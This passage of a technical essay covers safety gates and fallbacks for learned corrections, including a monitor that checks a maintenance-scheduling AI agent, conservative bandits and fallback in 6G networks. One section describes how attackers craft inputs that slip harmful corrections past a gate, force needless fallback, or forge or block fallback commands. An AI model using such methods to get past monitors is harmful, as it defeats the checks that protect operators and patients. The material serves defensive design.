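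The theorem does not guarantee that emergency braking is safe, because it applies only if the final action satisfies the constraint, and full braking may not. The shift to a heavy car with weak actuators also weakens the fallback. Ignoring drag and slope, it reduces maximum braking from 4 to 2.5 metres per second squared, so stopping from 20 metres per second takes 80 metres instead of 50. A designer who tracks how often the system resorts to full braking would at least see the problem developing.

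### When the gate changes the cases it sees

A gate can also cause a shift by itself. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes a monitor for an AI agent that schedules machine maintenance. A model predicts from sensor readings how many more cycles a machine will last. That number should never rise and should fall by at most one per cycle, so the monitor compares each prediction with recent ones it accepted for the same machine. If the new prediction does not fit, a human planner takes over.

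The monitor does not add rejected predictions to its history. If it rejects a prediction that moved for a legitimate reason, it compares the next one with an outdated history and may reject that too, so rejections come in runs. When Arunkumar and colleagues calibrated the threshold as if the monitor had accepted every reading, the monitor rejected 14.0% of normal readings on one data set, against a target of 5%.

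They addressed this by treating a machine's whole history as one calibration case and running the monitor on it exactly as in use. The monitor then rejected 2.7% of normal readings across the full set of test data. With this method, a 5% target needs at least 19 complete histories, whereas the usual method would need 19 readings. Zhou and colleagues point out a similar problem with calibrating their margin on whole episodes, because changing the margin changes the driving, which means calibrating again.

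### Rules that keep adjusting

If the true value arrives soon after each answer, a gate can keep learning without assuming that the future resembles the past. Sani, Neu and Lazaric (2014), in *Exploiting easy data in online optimization*, give such a rule for losses between 0 and 1. The baseline has a fixed weight of 1 − η, where η is at most 1/2, and the correction starts with a weight w of η. In each round, the system uses the correction with probability equal to its share of the total weight. When the outcome arrives, the system multiplies w by 1 − ηΔ, where Δ is the correction's loss minus the baseline's, so the correction loses weight when it does worse than the baseline and gains weight when it does better.

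The total weight starts at 1, and each round multiplies it by 1 − ηsΔ. Since log(1 + z) is never more than z, the logarithm of the total weight is at most −η times the sum of sΔ, which is the system's expected extra loss compared with the baseline. But the total can never fall below the baseline's own weight, 1 − η. Therefore

expected extra loss over all rounds ≤ −log(1 − η)/η ≤ 2 log 2,

or about 1.39. This holds for any number of rounds and any sequence of outcomes, so over a million rounds the average cost is negligible.

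This protection makes the rule slow to adopt good corrections. With η = 0.05 and a correction that reduces the loss by 0.2 in every round, the system takes about 300 rounds to reach the point where it uses the correction half the time. Sani and colleagues also bound how much the system's total loss can exceed the learned method's. If the baseline's total loss is at most C and η is chosen to suit C, the bound is 2√(C log C), or 166 for C = 1,000.

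*SafePredict* (Kocak, Ramirez and colleagues, 2017) uses similar weights to control a different quantity, the error rate among accepted predictions. Its rule assigns each refusal a loss equal to the target error rate. In the long run, the error rate among accepted predictions stays within the target whatever the data, and if the predictor's own error rate is below the target, the rule refuses only a finite number of times. Because the guarantee is an average over time, the error rate can still exceed the target for a month after staying below it for a year.

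The problem is harder if the system sees only the result of the option it chose. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, give the example of a company that wants to try new versions of its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any point. Let μ₀ be the average reward per round from the existing version and a the share that the company can afford to lose. The requirement is

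total expected reward after t rounds ≥ (1 − a) μ₀ t, for every t.

The company makes room for experiments by using the existing version. If μ₀ is 0.5 and a is 10%, each round with the existing version adds 0.05 to the surplus over the required total. An untested version might earn nothing, which would use up 0.45, so the company can run its first trial after nine rounds with the existing version. As results accumulate, the company replaces the assumption that the new version earns nothing with a lower confidence bound, and each trial requires less surplus.

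Wu and colleagues prove that this rule satisfies the requirement in every round with high probability. It loses more reward than unrestricted experimenting does, by an amount of the order of K/(a μ₀), apart from a logarithmic factor, where K is the number of alternatives. Halving the permitted loss therefore doubles the extra reward lost, and no rule can do much better in the worst case. The proof assumes that each version's average reward stays constant. A variant of the rule allows the alternatives' rewards to change arbitrarily, but the baseline's reward must still be constant, and the proven bound on the extra loss grows with 1/(a μ₀)².

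The requirement concerns expected rewards, so an unlucky company could still run short of cash. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the rewards actually received. Relying on the baseline for longer does not replace experiments. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) notes that data from the baseline's choices may support good estimates for only a limited range of options. The designer of an estimator usually has an easier task, because the system can compute the corrected answer in the background and compare both answers with the truth once it is known.

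### Late and missing outcomes

Delay weakens these rules by different amounts. Under Sani and colleagues' rule, a correction that turns bad keeps its weight until the first bad outcome arrives. A simple repair for a delay of D rounds is to run D + 1 copies of the rule in rotation, so that each copy's last result arrives before its next turn. The limit on the extra loss then becomes 1.39(D + 1), or about 35 for an hourly forecast with a 24-hour delay. This is still a constant, but it is no longer negligible over a few weeks.

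The company in Wu and colleagues' example is better protected, because late results loosen its lower confidence bounds without making them invalid. The company therefore experiments more slowly but stays within its limit.

Missing outcomes do more damage, because Kocak and colleagues' rule requires a record of whether the predictor was right even in rounds when the system refused its answer. If the system ignores those rounds, a run of errors can push the predictor's weight so low that its answers are rarely accepted again. If the system counts them as successes, a bad predictor regains its weight without evidence.

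The worst case is when the correction's own errors determine which outcomes go missing. Suppose surgeons operate only on knees where the scan shows a tear. If the correction removes a real tear from the image, nobody operates and nobody finds the mistake, so the recorded harm rate stays misleadingly low. The remedy is to find out the true outcome for a random sample of all cases, including those where nothing seems wrong.

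### Fallback in mobile networks

3GPP, which writes the standards for mobile networks, has studied learned models for tasks such as compressing a phone's reports on radio conditions, predicting the best antenna beam, and locating the phone. *R2 input to TR 38.843* (2023), a draft from that study, includes fallback to the existing non-AI method and considers letting either the network or the phone order it. In a later 3GPP specification, *38.300 v19.3.0*, the base station starts the monitoring and makes the decisions, even for models that run on the phone. *Toward AI-Native 6G Air Interface* (2026) lets the phone request fallback but also leaves control with the base station.

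The draft lists several things a monitor could track, but each has a limitation. The accuracy of beam predictions does not directly measure connection quality. A poor connection may have a cause other than the model. A change in the input statistics does not show whether the predictions have become worse. Checking accuracy also reduces the benefit of prediction, because the phone has to measure beams that the prediction was supposed to let it skip.

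According to the draft, monitoring data must arrive in time. But Kumar (2026), in *Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G*, found no deadline in the 3GPP work items for a fallback to take effect. Kumar simulated 150 new controllers of varying quality, each replacing a trusted one just as conditions changed. Without any fallback, the accumulated shortfall in service averaged 47.0. Returning to the trusted controller when performance crossed a threshold reduced the average to 20.5, but delaying that return by five control steps raised it to 46.3, eliminating 97% of the fallback's benefit.

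Shifting weight gradually between the controllers worked better. The shortfall was 7.6 with no delay, 35.0 with a delay of five steps and 44.4 with a delay of 40 steps. The simulation is highly simplified and its steps have no fixed length in milliseconds, so we cannot use it to determine how fast a real network has to be. But it shows that a designer should test the fallback with the delay it will have in use.

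Kumar recommends that each device keep a non-AI method that it can start by itself after a timeout. A fallback that waits for an instruction from the base station may fail when the connection is the problem.

### One fault behind several components

The baseline, the correction and the gate often depend on the same sensors and equations, so the gate can miss errors that affect all three. If a drone's satellite receiver is 5 metres off, the filter's estimate shifts towards the wrong position, the network computes its correction from the same readings, and a gate that compares the corrected estimate with those readings finds a good match. A certificate derived from a wrong model has the same weakness.

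Suppose a correction is harmful in 5% of cases and the gate's check fails in 5%. If the two are independent, both happen in 0.25% of cases. If instead a sensor fault causes both in 1% of cases, while the totals stay at 5% and the remaining failures are independent, harmful corrections get through in about 1.2% of cases, more than four times as many. Separate tests of the correction and the gate would not show this difference, so the designer has to test them together and include sensor faults.

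Two checks in the maintenance system depend on the same prediction of a machine's remaining life. One examines the prediction before the agent acts, and a later one compares the urgency of the agent's decision with the urgency the prediction implies. If a faulty sensor makes a failing machine look healthy, an agent that relies on the prediction passes the later check. The comparison with the machine's past predictions offers some protection against a sudden fault, because the fault did not affect earlier readings. A slow drift could still pass, since each accepted prediction becomes part of the history used to check the next.

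This failure gives little warning because all the components agree. The best remedy is to give the gate a source of information that the baseline and the correction do not use, such as a second sensor of a different type. Zhou and colleagues' cruise-control results do not cover this problem because their filter reads the true state from the simulator.

### A baseline not worth matching

A system that is no worse than its baseline can still be useless if the baseline is too inaccurate for the task. In 3GPP's simulations of a cluttered factory, learned methods located 90% of devices to within a metre, while a conventional method needed a margin of over 15 metres to cover the same share. For a robot that has to find a particular shelf, falling back to the conventional position would be as bad as having no position.

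The baseline can also deteriorate during use. In *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts*, Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026) weakened the actuators of a simulated four-legged robot to 76% of their strength mid-run. The frozen controller then settled at 43% of its normal performance. Adding a correction, with limits on its size and direction, raised this to 67%. Falling back to the baseline would have met a "no worse" guarantee but left the robot at 43%.

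Jayasinghe and colleagues' gate also assumes that the baseline controller's command still broadly stabilises the robot, so it weakens any part of the correction that opposes that command. If the command has become dangerous, the gate weakens the part of the correction that the robot needs. They state this assumption openly and have a good reason for it. When they increased the friction under the robot's feet, the frozen controller kept 93% of its normal performance, while three methods that adapted without this gate fell to between 33% and 45%.

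Δ stays the same if both answers get worse by the same amount, so monitoring only Δ can hide the decline. The designer therefore has to track the baseline's loss against a fixed requirement. When neither answer meets the requirement, the system needs a third option, such as landing the drone or repeating the scan.

### Hostile inputs

A calibrated harm budget does not protect against an attacker who can influence the inputs, and who may try to make the gate admit a harmful correction or to force the system back to the baseline. The attacker chooses the cases, so they are not exchangeable with the calibration cases, and the total variation distance between the two distributions can be close to 1.

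Making the model harder to fool does not necessarily make the gate safer. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) compared image classifiers trained on attacked inputs, which is the usual defence. Several of these training methods raised accuracy under attack but made the model's uncertainty a worse guide to which answers were wrong. Suppose an attack makes the original model wrong on 50 images and the gate rejects 40 of those answers, so 10 errors get through. If training on attacked inputs reduces the errors to 40 but the model is confident about half of them, 20 get through. Sournac and colleagues propose a training method that also stabilises the uncertainty under attack. Whichever method a designer uses, the figure to report is the number of errors that pass the gate.

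There is also a theoretical reason to expect no easy solution. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (2026) cites a result that a rejection rule robust to attacks of a given size yields a classifier robust to attacks of half that size. Suppose a gated classifier accepts every original input with the right label, and never accepts a wrong label after an attacker has moved the input by up to ε. To classify an input that an attacker has moved by up to ε/2, search within ε/2 of it for any point that the gate accepts, and return that point's label. The search can succeed because the original input is one such point, and the label is right because every such point is within ε of the original. The search may be far too slow to use, but the argument shows that robust rejection does not avoid the difficulty of robust classification.

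Arunkumar and colleagues measured attacks on their maintenance system using jet engine data. Their monitor, which relies on physical limits, cut the share of readings from healthy engines on which an undetected attacker could succeed from 52.9% to 4.6%. For failing engines, where the attacker wants to suppress a necessary repair, the share fell from 15.1% to zero. The monitor was clearly a stronger defence here than a general anomaly detector or a model trained on attacked inputs, which an attacker who adapted to the defence still defeated on 50.4% and 48.5% of readings respectively. But an attacker who cannot change a decision may still force the system to hand cases to a human planner, which stops it from doing useful work.

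Kumar notes that an attacker may also target the fallback command. Forging the command removes the benefit of the learned model, and blocking it leaves a failing model in use. Authentication helps against forgery but not against blocking, which is another reason to let the device start the fallback itself. A sudden rise in refusals is worth investigating as a possible attack, even though every refusal looks like the gate working correctly.

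### Combining gated answers

A result computed from several answers can get worse even when none of the answers does. Suppose two drones' filters each place their drone 2 metres too far along a track. The computed distance between the drones is then exactly right. If the gate accepts a perfect correction for one drone but refuses the correction for the other, the distance is wrong by 2 metres, although neither position estimate got worse. The same can happen when a doctor compares a patient's scans from two dates. An artefact in both scans cancels out, but correcting only the recent scan can make the patient appear to have changed.

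The remedy is to measure the loss on the result people use and to accept or reject the corrections together. Mobile networks have a strict version of this problem when a phone compresses its reports with one neural network and the base station decodes them with a matching one. If only one end falls back, the two can no longer work together. Kumar proposes that both ends either switch together or enter an agreed recovery state.

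Harm rates also add up. If a system has ten independent gates and each has a 5% chance of a harmful admission, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

If ten gates each have a 5% chance of allowing a harmful correction, and the harms are not independent, the chance of at least one harm can be anywhere from 5%, if they all coincide, to 50%, if no two do. Limiting each gate's chance to 0.5% keeps the overall chance within 5% however the harms overlap, but each gate then needs many more calibration cases.

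In a chain of estimators, each new correction shifts the distribution of inputs to the later gates, which were calibrated on the old outputs. Changing an early step therefore requires recalibrating every later gate. Tan's framework for a single engineering step has the same limitation.

### Harm concentrated in one group

A harm budget of α across all cases allows a harm rate as high as α/p within a group that makes up a share p of them. With a 5% budget, half the cases in a group that makes up a tenth of the total can be harmed if no cases outside the group are. Arunkumar and colleagues' limit on false alarms is likewise an average over machines. In a fleet of 20, a 5% average would allow the monitor to reject every normal reading from one machine.

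When harm is concentrated in one group, the overall harm rate also depends on that group's share of patients. Suppose all the harm falls on that tenth of cases, and a hospital starts serving an area where the group makes up 30% of patients. The overall harm rate rises from 5% to 15%, even though the correction works exactly as before for every kind of patient.

Overall results can easily miss harm to a small group. A group that makes up 2% of 1,000 held-out cases has only 20 cases, and even if the correction harmed none of them, the group's true harm rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. The designer has to collect extra cases from small groups and report their results separately, and can then set a separate threshold for each group. Checking many groups for harm brings back the problem of reusing held-out data, so the designer should confirm any finding on fresh cases.

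### When the fallback is a person

The earlier accounting of harm assumed that a refused case ends exactly as it would have without the learned model. This may not be true of a person, who can lose practice when software handles most of the work. The change in average loss then has a second term:

P(G = 1) × E[Δ | G = 1] + P(G = 0) × (average increase in the fallback's loss on refused cases).

Suppose a tenth of cases are difficult, and engineers working without AI failed on 10% of those and 2% of routine cases, for an overall failure rate of 2.8%. An AI system now handles all the routine cases and fails on 1.5% of them, while its gate sends the difficult ones to the engineers. If the engineers are as good as before, the overall rate falls to 2.35%. If lack of practice doubles their failure rate on difficult cases to 20%, the overall rate rises to 3.35%, which is worse than having no AI,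 even though the gate sorted every case correctly.

Tan warns that an engineer who has seen the AI's rejected answer may copy its mistake. Engineers should therefore record their own answers before they see the AI's.

The fallback's average failure rate is a poor measure of whether the engineers have lost skill, because it rises as soon as the gate sends them only the difficult cases. Testing them occasionally on past cases of known difficulty is a fairer check. The designer could also send them a random 5% of the routine cases, which in this example would add only about 0.02 percentage points to the overall failure rate. This would give them some practice and show whether the AI system still outperforms them on the cases it handles. But routine work is limited preparation for difficult cases, so the engineers would also need regular practice on old difficult ones.
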